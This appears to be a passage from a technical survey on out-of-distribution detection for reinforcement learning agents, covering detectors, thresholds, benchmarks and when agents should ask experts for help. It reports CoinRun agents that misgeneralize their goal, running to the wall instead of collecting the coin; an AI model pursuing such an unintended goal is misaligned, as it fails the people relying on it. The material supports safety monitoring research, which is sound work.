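Class labels helped the image detectors because they were used to train the features and to divide the data into groups. A reinforcement learning agent has no class labels. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that a situation has no single correct answer, because many policies can act differently in it and do equally well.

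### Inputs that depend on the agent

A classifier's answer has no effect on the next photograph it receives, but, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) points out, an agent's action affects its next observation. The effects of a fault can therefore spread. If one engine of a simulated lunar lander sticks, the lander drifts into positions it never visited in training, and these may be easier to detect than the fault itself. But the policy may compensate for the fault so well that the observations stay ordinary.

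The agent also collects its own training data, and the data change as the policy improves. For example, a lander often tumbles and crashes early in training but hardly ever does by the end, so tumbles are in the training data but rare in runs of the finished policy. Haider and colleagues fit their detector to runs of a given policy, ideally a finished one. A detector fitted this way may raise an alarm in situations the agent has learned to recover from.

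The anomaly may also lie in how the environment responds to the agent's actions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* separates sensory shifts, which change only the observations (a car trained by day drives at night), from semantic shifts, which change the dynamics (the tyres have less grip). When a car brakes on an icy road, its initial speed and the decision to brake are both ordinary, but its speed a moment later is higher than training would predict. A detector that scores one observation at a time cannot detect this. It also cannot detect a sensor delay, because an observation that arrives ten steps late still shows a real and familiar state.

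Researchers disagree about which of these changes a detector should flag. Haider and colleagues count only changes in dynamics as out-of-distribution and treat sensor noise as a separate problem. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) counts both changed dynamics and states the agent rarely met in training.

### Clean episodes, rewards and simulated faults

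*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance* also states that reinforcement learning has no ground truth or labels. This is true of class labels but too strong in general, because developers usually have some of the other two kinds.

A developer can run the agent in its training environment and label every step "in-distribution". These episodes are enough to fit most of the detectors below. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) describes training a network to model normal data as the usual approach to anomaly detection in general.

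Rewards label how well an episode went, but not whether the environment was new. An agent can do badly in a familiar environment after an unlucky start, and it can do well in a new one. Haider and colleagues connect the two kinds of label by considering extreme cases. They expect a minor change to neither harm the policy's performance nor trigger the detector, and a severe change to do both. They mostly leave aside the cases in between.

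Simulators can also produce outliers with in/out labels. Mittag and colleagues inject nine kinds of fault into episodes of up to 500 steps. Each fault starts at step 166, and they label every step from then on as "out". They add faults such as sensor noise to recorded episodes, but they simulate a stuck engine while the agent is acting, because editing a recording wouldn't show where the lander would have gone.

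These labels record when the fault began, which isn't always when it had an effect. In one test, the fault gradually enlarges the changes in the lander's state over 200 steps, so the first steps labelled "out" are nearly indistinguishable from clean ones. In another, the fault acts only when the policy fires the main engine, but the steps between firings are also labelled "out".

If a detector is tuned on simulated faults, its settings may suit only those faults, the same risk as with validation images. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that later detectors could overfit its public collection of faults, and recommends holding out whole families of faults for testing.

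### Actions as classes

*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the agent's own actions in place of class labels. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the published version, call the method MDX. It works as follows:

1. Run the policy and record, at every step, the features that the policy network computes for the state, together with the chosen action.
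2. Reduce the features to the 50 directions in which they vary most.
3. For each action, compute the mean and covariance of the features recorded with it.
4. Score a new state by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest action mean.

MDX needs neither human labels nor known outliers. It estimates a separate covariance for each action, whereas Lee and colleagues pooled the covariance over all classes.

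In its basic form, MDX also sets its threshold with a formula instead of a calibration set. If the features for an action are Gaussian, the squared distance of that action's states from their mean follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, so 5% of those states score above 67.5. Taking the minimum over all actions can only lower the score, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

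This assumes that the developer knows the true mean and covariance. If the agent has used one action only 200 times, the formula for new examples from the discussion of thresholds gives an average squared distance of $201 \times 50 / 148 \approx 68$ instead of 50. Nearly half of the ordinary states for this action would then raise an alarm, unless they were close to another action's mean. The published version adds a variant based on conformal inference, which does not need the Gaussian assumption.

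Another variant deals with odd states in the training data, such as those an agent reaches while exploring. It estimates the mean and covariance from the subset of the data with the smallest covariance determinant, which in one dimension means the smallest variance. For example, if a single feature has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the ordinary mean is 22 and the variance is 1,522, so 100 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of only 4. If the developer keeps only the four values with the smallest variance, 1 to 4, the mean is 2.5 and the variance is 1.25, and the squared distance of 100 rises to about 7,600. The developer doesn't need to label any state as odd but must decide what share of the data to keep. If that share is too small, the estimate also leaves out rare but legitimate states.

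While an agent is still learning, MDX refits the means and covariances on a moving window of recent states, because the network's features change with the policy. The window length is another setting. A long window mixes features from different versions of the network, while a short one contains few examples of each action.

#### How well an action replaces a class

An agent can take the same action in very different situations. A lander might fire its main engine to slow a fast descent or to hover just above the ground. If the features of these two situations form separate groups, grouping states by action fits a single Gaussian to both. A state halfway between the groups would then look typical, as in the earlier example of two classes in the plane.

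Actions also carry less information than class labels. When a person labels a photograph "cat", the label may add information that the network's features lack. If an agent always takes its most probable action, the features already determine the action, so the action adds no information. Grouping situations by action only divides the feature space into regions, much as clustering would. If the policy wrongly picks the left engine in some situation, the detector still groups that situation with the others in which the policy picks the left engine.

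Grouping by action can still be useful, since Cohen and colleagues' detector worked well with clusters that matched the true classes only imperfectly. But a developer has no particular reason to expect this grouping to be the best for detection, and could cluster the features directly instead.

Continuous actions don't divide the data into groups. The 2021 version of the paper claims that the method extends to DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, but doesn't explain how. A developer could divide each component of the action into ranges, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of components. For a controller that sets the strengths of 22 magnets, even two ranges per magnet would give $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, groups. Fitting one Gaussian to all the data is simpler, but the Gaussian would again cover gaps where there is no data.

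### The entropy of the policy

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, propose PEOC, a score that needs no fitting at all once the policy exists. In a state $s$, many policies give a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ and pick one at random. PEOC scores a state by the entropy of these probabilities:

$$S(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

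With four actions, the entropy of the action probabilities is 1.39 if all are equally likely and 0.17 if one has a 97% probability and the others 1% each. Sedlmeier and colleagues expect training to lower the entropy in the states the agent meets, because good behaviour is usually not random. States with high entropy should then be the unfamiliar ones.

This is similar to the softmax score for classifiers and has the same weakness. The entropy can be high in a familiar state where two actions are equally good, and low in an unfamiliar state. Some training algorithms also reward high entropy to encourage exploration, so the strength of that reward partly determines how far the entropy falls.

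Sedlmeier and colleagues tested the idea on CoinRun, a jumping game with computer-generated levels. They trained each policy on four levels and labelled every state from newly generated levels as "out", even though parts of a new level may look familiar. They kept only the 8 of 40 policies that reached the maximum return, so they used outcome labels to choose which policies to test.

The entropy fell during training, as expected, but detection got worse. The AUROC ranged from 70.6% to 78.4% with a snapshot of the policy taken after its first update, and from 51.6% to 76.1% with the finished policy. The early policy had barely begun to learn, so training away the randomness in familiar states is unlikely to explain its better results. The snapshot is also a setting that has to be chosen, and in-distribution states alone don't show which one works best.

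PEOC doesn't apply directly to agents that estimate the value of each action instead of assigning probabilities to actions. For continuous actions, a policy often samples actions from a Gaussian, whose entropy depends only on its spread. In many implementations the spread is the same in every state, so the entropy contains no information about the input.

### Predicting the next state

To detect a change in dynamics, a detector has to compare the actual outcome with the expected one. Haider and colleagues train models that predict the next state from the current state and action. Predictions far into the future tend to be poor, but the detector needs only one-step predictions because it can check each transition as it occurs.

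The next state itself is the training target, so the models need no human labels. Each model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every number in the next state $s'$, and training minimises

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(s' - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The variance lets the model represent inherently noisy transitions. Haider and colleagues train five models, each on a different random resample of the clean transitions. The models' predictions should agree where there is plenty of data, but may differ elsewhere.

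At run time, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each of the five models and measures the squared error of all 1,000 against the actual next state. It then combines the errors into one score. The threshold comes from clean transitions that the models haven't trained on. Five models and 200 draws were enough in all of the paper's experiments, but Haider and colleagues call the choice of how to combine the errors nontrivial.

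Suppose a state has only one number, all the models predict 0, and the actual outcome is 1. If the predicted standard deviation is 1, the outcome is ordinary. If it is 0.1, the outcome is ten standard deviations away. The average squared error is about 2 in the first case and 1.01 in the second, so averaging ranks the ordinary outcome as more unusual. The smallest of the 1,000 squared errors is close to 0 in the first case and about 0.46 in the second, so it ranks them correctly. Mittag and colleagues use the smallest error in their version of the detector.

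The smallest error can be low even in a state unlike any in training, where the models are least reliable. The five models may disagree widely there, and one of 1,000 scattered predictions can easily land near the true outcome. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL* makes a related criticism, that detectors of changed transitions don't identify unfamiliar states. Its method learns the transitions with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, and uses conformal prediction to set a limit on the reconstruction error.

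A developer can also score the disagreement itself, as another detector in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark does. If $\hat{s}_m$ is the prediction of model $m$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average over $M$ models, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat{s}_m - \bar{s} \rVert^2.$$

This score doesn't use the actual next state, so the detector can raise an alarm before the agent acts. For the same reason, it can't detect when a familiar action has had an unfamiliar effect. On the icy road, all the models make the same wrong prediction about how fast the car will slow down.

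### Features of a time window

Some faults are visible only over several steps. Suppose a sensor's errors have a variance of 1 and are independent from step to step. A fault raises the correlation between consecutive errors to 0.9 but leaves their variance at 1. Each error has the same distribution as before, so a score computed from one error at a time has an AUROC of 50%. However, the average error over ten steps has a variance of 0.73 instead of 0.1. The change in error from one step to the next has a variance of 0.2 instead of 2, so a detector that flags unusually large jumps would rate the faulty sensor as more normal than a working one.

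DEXTER, a 2024 detector, is meant for reinforcement learning settings without class labels. According to Mittag and colleagues, it extracts time-series features from the observations and scores them with an ensemble of isolation forests. Typical time-series features are the mean, the slope, and the correlation between neighbouring steps over a window of time.

An isolation forest is a collection of random trees. Each tree splits the data at a random value of a random feature, then keeps splitting the parts in the same way until the points are separate. Unusual points need fewer splits. For example, if the values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, a first split at a random value between 1 and 100 has a 97% chance of isolating the 100. A point gets a high anomaly score if it needs few splits on average across the trees.

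The developer fits the forests to windows from clean episodes and needs no labels beyond knowing that those episodes are clean. But the developer must also choose the features and the window length, and clean episodes don't show which features a future fault will disturb. If the features leave out the correlation between steps, the forests may miss the faulty sensor. A long window gives more precise estimates, but for a while after a fault begins, most of the data in it is still normal.

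### Distance in a learned latent space

Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, use a detector to decide which of two controllers should run a particle accelerator. Normally, a trained policy sets the strengths of 22 magnets. When the beam looks unfamiliar, a slower method takes over. This method needs no model of the accelerator and adjusts the magnets by following measured improvements in beam quality.

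The actions are continuous, so they provide no classes. Saxena and Scheinker instead train a variational autoencoder on 680,000 simulated beam profiles, each with 16,000 numbers, and compress every profile to three. Training pushes these three numbers towards independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. For such a distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance is just the sum of squares:

$$S(x) = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + z_3^2.$$

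The developer must choose the number of latent dimensions, but needs no examples of outliers to do so. With two dimensions, the network reconstructed ordinary profiles poorly and the latent values were far from Gaussian, so the researchers used three.

The threshold should come from actual clean profiles rather than the Gaussian formula. If the latent values were exactly Gaussian, 95% of clean profiles would have a distance below 2.8, or a squared distance below 7.8. Saxena and Scheinker report values of roughly 2 to 4 for most of the central clean region, and 5 to 6 when one magnet has moved far out of place. A threshold of 2.8 would flag too many clean profiles if these are distances, and a threshold of 7.8 would miss the displaced magnet if they are squared distances. Saxena and Scheinker propose setting the threshold from the distances of training profiles, but their 10,000 test profiles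 would be better for this.

The clean profiles come from small random changes to an expert's magnet settings, not from the policy's own runs, so the detector measures how far the beam is from what the expert's settings produce. The policy may have learned to handle a wider range of beams than those settings produce, or it may fail on some of the beams they do produce. The test with the moving magnet shows that the score rises as the beam gets worse. Saxena and Scheinker leave a full test of the switching controller to future work, so it isn't clear how much the switch improves control.

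### One threshold per episode

If the threshold allows false alarms on 5% of clean steps, a clean episode of 200 steps produces ten false alarms on average. If the steps were independent, practically every clean episode would contain at least one. If instead the score stayed constant throughout each episode, 5% of clean episodes would consist entirely of false alarms and the rest would have none. Both cases average ten per episode, so a developer can't work out from the per-step rate how often the agent will stop for no reason.

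Conformal p-values for individual steps also assume that the steps are exchangeable, which they are not within an episode. A lander starts high up and ends on the ground, and each state resembles the one before it.

Whole episodes can be exchangeable even though their steps are not. The developer gives each episode a single score, the highest that any of its steps receives:

$$M = \max_t S_t.$$

With 199 clean calibration episodes, the threshold is the tenth-highest value of $M$. By the same proof as for single inputs, a new clean episode exceeds this threshold with probability at most 5%. The detector can raise an alarm at the first step whose score passes the threshold, without waiting for the episode to end. The 5% bound covers all the steps of an episode together, and episodes may differ in length.

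For next-state models, Mittag and colleagues' benchmark sets the threshold at the highest held-out clean score, which can give a similar guarantee. The highest step score in 19 held-out clean episodes is also the highest of their 19 values of $M$, so a new clean episode exceeds it with probability at most 1/20. This requires holding out whole episodes. If the developer splits individual transitions at random, steps from the same episode end up in both the training and held-out sets, and the argument fails.

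The policy and the environment must also stay fixed. A retrained policy visits different states, so the developer needs new clean episodes. An agent that keeps learning never meets this condition exactly. Switching to a fallback controller after an alarm does not weaken the guarantee for the *first* alarm, because until then the episode runs as the calibration episodes did. A particle accelerator that runs all day has no natural episodes, and consecutive hours of one run may be too similar to replace them.

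### The cost in detection delay

Limiting false alarms per episode rather than per step requires a higher threshold, which generally delays the alarm after a fault. Suppose clean step scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.64 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm per step, while a 5% chance per 200-step episode requires a threshold of 3.47. The table shows the average number of steps until the first alarm after a fault raises the mean score, assuming the episode doesn't end first.

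| Rise in the mean score | Threshold for 5% per step | Threshold for 5% per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3,900 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 150 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 14 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Mittag and colleagues measure the detection delay from the start of the fault to the first later score above the threshold. If an episode has no alarm, they count the alarm as coming at the last step. Severe faults are detected with almost no delay, but a mild one may go unnoticed until the episode is over. The delay means little without the false-alarm rate, since even the score in the first row, which doesn't respond to the fault at all, seems to detect it after 20 steps.

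A developer can recover some of the lost time by adding up evidence over several steps. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, an old method from statistics that Mittag and colleagues include in their benchmark, replaces the score $S_t$ by

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + S_t - \nu - k),$$

where $\nu$ is the average clean score and $k$ is a small allowance. On clean data the sum keeps falling back to 0, but after a lasting rise of more than $k$ it tends to grow with every step. The developer can calibrate the highest $g_t$ of each clean episode exactly as before. In the example with a rise of 2, setting $k = 1$ shortens the average delay from 14 steps to about four at the same false-alarm rate per episode.

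That choice of $k$ suits a fault that raises the mean score by 2. If the fault raises it by only 0.5, the sum still tends to fall back to 0. The developer therefore needs some idea of how large the faults will be and how long they will last, which clean episodes can't provide.

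## What tests on reinforcement learning agents show

Researchers use different kinds of label to evaluate detectors on agents, which limits what each test can show. Mittag and colleagues checked whether a detector's scores separate faulty steps from clean ones. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used a detector to determine when a game-playing agent should ask for help, and measured the reward. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) checked whether alarms went off in the episodes where a robot failed.

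| Test | Data to fit the score | Data to set the threshold | Labels to judge the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated lander | clean episodes | clean episodes | in/out labels, from injected faults |
| CoinRun game | training levels, or only the policy itself | training levels | outcome labels: did the agent get the coin? |
| Robot arms | successful demonstrations | successful runs | outcome labels: did the robot finish the task? |

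Only the lander test measures outlier detection directly. In the other two, a detector can respond to a real change in the environment without improving its score, if the alarm comes too late to help or the robot succeeds anyway.

### Nine faults on a simulated lander

Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 clean episodes of one trained policy, then tested them on 20 episodes for each of nine faults. The lander's state is eight numbers, including its height, speed and tilt. Six detectors use methods described earlier. The other two are a kernel density estimate, which gives a high score to states with few clean states nearby, and Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly the lander's path moves away from the most similar clean path.

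These labels can give misleading results because a clean episode also changes over time, as the lander descends and comes to rest. To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of *clean* episodes "out". Lyapunov divergence had an AUROC of 81.2% and the density estimate 37.6%, although there was no fault to detect. Comparing the steps before and after a fault would therefore raise the score of Lyapunov divergence and lower that of the density estimate for reasons unrelated to the fault. Mittag and colleagues instead compare each faulty step with the same step of a clean episode, which reduces the average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence from 90.1% to 53.9%.

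The next table gives averages over the nine faults. The false-alarm column is the share of clean steps flagged when the threshold catches 95% of faulty ones, so a detector that can't tell the two apart would get about 95%. Finding that threshold requires labels for which steps are in- or out-of-distribution. The delay is measured with a threshold based on clean episodes alone. An episode without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the time from the start of the fault to the end of the episode.

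| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-state models, smallest error | 87.4% | 37.8% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 83.9% | 38.4% | 49 |
| Density estimate | 73.0% | 60.9% | 163 |
| Disagreement between models | 72.0% | 64.2% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 70.5% | 66.8% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.9% | 74.3% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 53.9% | 74.2% | 262 |
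| CUSUM | 49.5% | 80.6% | 146 |

The averages hide large differences between faults. For each fault, the following table lists the detector with the highest AUROC.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | time-series features | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | time-series features | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.9 |
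| Readings shuffled in time | time-series features | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Regime switch (all readings shift and spread out) | density estimate | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Stuck engine | density estimate | 91.9% | 50.9% | 45 |
| Larger movements | next-state models | 92.7% | 17.0% | 297 |
| Movements that grow gradually | next-state models | 86.9% | 48.7% | 326 |
| Delayed observations | next-state models | 69.7% | 84.6% | 323 |
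| Larger movements, main engine only | next-state models | 63.6% | 87.6% | 334 |

The first four faults make the readings look abnormal, and detectors find them almost perfectly. Delayed observations still show familiar states, and the main-engine fault leaves many of the steps labelled "out" unaffected. For both faults, even the best detector flags most clean steps when set to catch 95% of the faulty ones.

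A developer would need to know which fault to expect before using the second table to choose a detector. Not knowing makes surprisingly little difference to AUROC. Choosing the best detector for each fault gives an average of 89.3%, only two points higher than using the next-state models for every fault. On the five faults where another detector was best, the next-state models still averaged about 95%. But the developer would need examples of some faults to discover that the next-state models are the best single choice.

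### Good rankings and late alarms

The detector with the highest average AUROC was also the slowest to raise an alarm. It raises one only when a score exceeds the highest score from held-out clean data. A fault can push scores well above clean scores at the same time step without exceeding that threshold. The detector raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes with the main-engine fault, which is reported as an average delay of 334 steps.

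For larger movements, time-series features had a slightly lower AUROC than the next-state models (89.9% compared with 92.7%) but raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297. Most detectors set their threshold at a high percentile of the clean scores instead of the maximum, so part of the difference in speed comes from the threshold, not the score.

A short detection delay can also come from false alarms. With delayed observations, time-series features raised an alarm after 73 steps on average, but their AUROC was only 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from chance. The paper's tables don't give the share of clean steps that each detector flags at its actual threshold, so they don't show how many of the early alarms happened by chance.

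The results also depend on the size of the fault. The AUROC of 92.7% for larger movements came from a fault that made every change in the lander's state 2.2 times as large as normal. When the changes were only 15% larger than normal, the same detector's AUROC fell to 60.8%. A summary that says only that it "detects changed dynamics" could therefore mislead developers about small faults.

When the engine is stuck, the density estimate detects the unusual states that the lander reaches as a result. It doesn't use the actions, so it can't detect that the engine isn't responding to commands. Comparing the same step in a clean and a faulty episode doesn't remove this effect, since one lander may be on the ground while the other is still in the air. Mittag and colleagues include such consequences on purpose, because a real fault would have them too.

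The paper presents the results as a demonstration of the benchmark, with one environment and one policy. The ranking may differ for agents that receive images or have many more state variables. The test also doesn't measure whether an alarm comes early enough to prevent a crash. Five of the faults only alter recordings, so the policy never acts on the corrupted readings.

### A coin in the wrong place

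In CoinRun, the jumping game in which Sedlmeier and colleagues tested policy entropy, a coin is the only source of reward, and researchers can change the environment just by moving it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent still jumps over gaps and avoids enemies, but it usually passes the coin and runs to the right-hand wall.

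This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the rewards couldn't distinguish the goal the developer meant from the other. More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in new levels. But the developer has to know in advance to vary the coin's position.

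Trinh and colleagues kept the original training levels and let the agent either choose its own action or ask an expert for one at each step. The expert was a second agent that they trained on levels with randomly placed coins. They tested each method on 1,000 levels and compared the rewards at equal rates of asking.

The simplest methods use the agent's confidence in its action. To set a threshold, Trinh and colleagues ran the agent on training levels and recorded the probability of its most likely action at every step. If the threshold is the 20th percentile, the agent asks for help when this probability is lower than in 80% of the training steps. Setting the threshold this way requires neither in-distribution/out-of-distribution labels nor outcome labels. In the terms used for other detectors, this threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 20% per step.

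On the levels with moved coins, the agent asked for help at almost exactly the same rate, so the 20th percentile led to requests in about 20% of steps. A detector that didn't respond to the change would produce the same rate. The agent also timed its requests poorly, asking most often at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin. Help still improved its reward. Four other measures of confidence, including entropy, did about equally well.

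Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to fit a boundary around normal observations. It did better than the action-based methods when applied to the agent's internal features, but only slightly better when applied to the images. However, having the agent ask for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat the action-based methods and roughly matched Deep SVDD.

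#### What the agent's features leave out

Trinh and colleagues trained two rules by reinforcement learning on the test levels to find out how much better a rule could do. Training used the rewards from those levels, which served as outcome labels that a developer wouldn't have before deployment. Both rules did far better than every other method, and better than the expert alone.

The rule based on the images triggered requests for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and in none when it wasn't. The rule based only on the original agent's features triggered them in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. Most of these requests came near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin.

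This resembles the label blindness argument, with rewards in place of a self-supervised task. An agent that can earn every reward by running to the right does not need to encode the coin. But the evidence for this explanation is indirect, and asking for help near ledges may be easier to learn than using faint information about the coin. The result also shows that a rule for when to ask for help can work well without detecting what has changed.

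Further training could change the features. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned the right goal when it kept training on levels with moved coins, without receiving any rewards there. Like training a detector on unlabelled deployment data, this approach requires access to the new environment but not labels from it.

### Why random requests did well

Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes later CoinRun results by Czempin and colleagues (2026). In these tests, a request hands control to the expert for the rest of the level. The baseline is to ask at random at the start of a level with probability $p$, which gives an average reward of

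$$(1-p)\,R_{\text{agent}} + p\,R_{\text{expert}},$$

where $R_{\text{agent}}$ and $R_{\text{expert}}$ are their average rewards when each plays alone. A detector is useful only if it does better than this at the same rate of asking. An ensemble of models and SVDD did not. The two best methods were the probability of the most likely action and a random request at every step.

An agent that asks for help at random at every step, rather than only at the start, is more likely to ask in levels that last longer. If the probability is 0.2% per step, an agent that gets the coin within 50 steps has about a 10% chance of asking. An agent that misses the coin and stays at the wall until the level ends after 1,000 steps has about an 86% chance. The score is a random number, with an AUROC of 50% on individual steps, but the rule still sends most of the help to levels where the agent is failing, because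 the time spent without a reward in effect serves as an outcome label.

Action confidence may have done better than in the 2024 test because of the change in who keeps control after a request. An agent that reaches the wall and then asks the expert for one action at a time is likely to turn back towards the wall whenever it resumes control. If the expert keeps control, one late request can be enough.

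Plaut suggests that the more sophisticated detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than researchers usually study. This hypothesis fits the earlier evidence on near outliers. He also warns that asking for help at random works only because the wrong goal is harmless in CoinRun, where the agent loses only time by running to the wall. If touching the wall killed the agent, asking for help later would be useless, and he proposes making this change in future tests.

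In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of producing rules for when an agent should ask an expert for help, across 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible rule. Their way of choosing between rules resembles tuning on hidden classes. They train a weaker agent on only a few tasks, then let it ask the original agent for help in the training environment. The weaker agent stands in for an agent in an unfamiliar environment, and the original agent for the expert.

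To decide how weak the weaker agent should be, the developer must know roughly how well the original agent performs in the new environment. Danesh and colleagues consider this a minimal assumption, but it requires outcome labels, even if only as a single average. They wanted the two agents to perform equally well in their respective roles, but to save computation they allowed the weaker agent up to five times the original agent's average reward in the new environment.

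Tests on robots show why the comparison with random requests for help is useful. *VLAConf* (2026) reports that a robot policy succeeded in 88.7% of 300 episodes without help and 92.3% when it always received help. Helping in a random 10% of episodes should therefore give about 89.1%. Using the Mahalanobis distance to choose that 10% gave 90.3%, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. The paper's own measure, an estimate of whether the task will succeed, gave 94.7%.

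*ENCP* (2026) reports a larger gain for an agent that follows instructions to find its way through buildings. The agent asks for help when a conformal method leaves too many possible actions. Its success rate rose from 71.2% to 91.1% when it asked at 32.3% of steps. A simulator always supplied the correct action, so some of the gain would occur even if the agent asked at random. The researchers also tried different thresholds after seeing the test results, so a developer can't assume that a threshold chosen in advance would do as well.

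### Robot arms and successful runs

Xu and colleagues studied robot arms that learn from successful human demonstrations instead of rewards. They fit a score to the demonstrations and set its threshold using successful runs of the trained policy. A developer could monitor a reinforcement learning policy in the same way.

Their method needs no examples of failure, but it does need outcome labels, because somebody has to check which calibration runs completed the task. On the hardest simulated task, assembling a frame, one of the policies succeeded in only 77% of ordinary test runs. If a developer calibrated on 100 such runs without checking them, about 23 would be failures. These would raise the threshold, as outliers would in any calibration set. If the failures had the highest scores, a threshold that flags 5% of the runs would catch only 5 of the 23, or about 22%.

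#### The score and the threshold

Their best-known score, logpZO, comes from a network $f$ that learns to turn observations into Gaussian noise. In training, it sees points on a straight line from an observation $O$ to random noise $Z$ and learns to predict the difference $Z - O$. For a new observation, the score is

$$S = \lVert O + f(O, 0) \rVert^2,$$

where the 0 marks the start of the line. Xu and colleagues expect the vector inside the bars to look like ordinary Gaussian noise for familiar observations and to be longer for unfamiliar ones. If the noise in training is independent of the observation, however, the best prediction at the start of the line is $-O$, because the noise averages to zero. A perfectly trained network would therefore give familiar observations a score of 0. The score seems closer to an autoencoder's error than to a likelihood, though it can still be useful.

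The threshold varies over the course of the task. A score may normally be 10 while the robot grasps an object and 2 while it moves the arm, so a constant threshold above 10 would miss a score of 8 during the movement. Xu and colleagues use one part of the successful runs to estimate the average score $\mu_t$ and a typical spread $s_t$ at each time. For every run in the other part, they compute the largest deviation

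$$M = \max_t \frac{S_t - \mu_t}{s_t}.$$

(Their appendix reverses the subtraction, which would limit low scores instead of high ones.) They then take the 95th percentile $h$ of these values and raise an alarm when $S_t > \mu_t + h s_t$. This applies the earlier episode-level threshold to deviations from a normal run, so it limits false alarms to about 5% of *successful* runs under the same conditions.

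#### Failures and changed environments

Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks. In half the settings, they moved the camera up by 10 cm during the run. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%, and so would a perfect detector of the camera change, because it would flag every run with a moved camera and no others, regardless of whether the robot failed. The test therefore measures failure detection rather than outlier detection, although the method uses an outlier score.

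The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. At 76%, a detector that raised an alarm on exactly 5% of successful runs would catch 57% of failures. A developer would probably get lower accuracy, because Xu and colleagues picked the best score for each setting after seeing the outcomes, and no single score was best in every setting.

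Xu and colleagues recommend logpZO, which was among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons, but half of these comparisons use "weighted accuracy", a measure that is hard to interpret. According to the paper's formula, it multiplies the share of failures caught by the proportion of runs that succeed. If 90% of runs succeed, a detector that raises an alarm on every run scores 90%. They say that logpZO did especially well on this measure, while random network distillation (RND) did well on balanced accuracy. RND trains one network to imitate another with fixed random weights, and scores an input by how much their outputs differ.

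The logpZO score has a clearer advantage in speed. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, an earlier method that compares 256 sampled action plans at every step. In simulation, STAC usually raised its alarms after a successful run would have finished. Xu and colleagues left STAC out of the tests on real robots because it was too slow.

In those tests, the robots had to fold a towel or wipe up a spill, and the changes from familiar conditions included a crumpled towel, a spatula next to the towel and a towel of a new colour. With thresholds set from ordinary successful runs, most scores did worse under these changes, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Results improved when Xu and colleagues calibrated on successful runs from the changed environment, but this requires first collecting runs there and labelling their outcomes.

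These alarms were false according to outcome labels, because the robot finished the task, but correct according to in/out labels, because the towel was different. Xu and colleagues add that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. A developer who agrees would have to define success more strictly before calibrating.

### Language-model agents

"In-distribution" is harder to define for a language-model agent. Plaut points out that developers rarely publish the original training data, and an input unlike the later fine-tuning data may still resemble something in the original data. Some recent work uses the results of asking for help to train agents to ask, instead of fitting a score to normal inputs.

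*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to ask a human a question. The reward depends on precision (the share of the agent's questions that were worth asking) and recall (the share of the necessary questions that it asked). After training, both improved on new tasks. Agents trained only on database queries also got better at asking questions in software engineering tasks, and vice versa. The paper presents this as evidence of a general skill. But both kinds of task come from the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether the skill extends to gaps in information that the benchmark's designers didn't anticipate.

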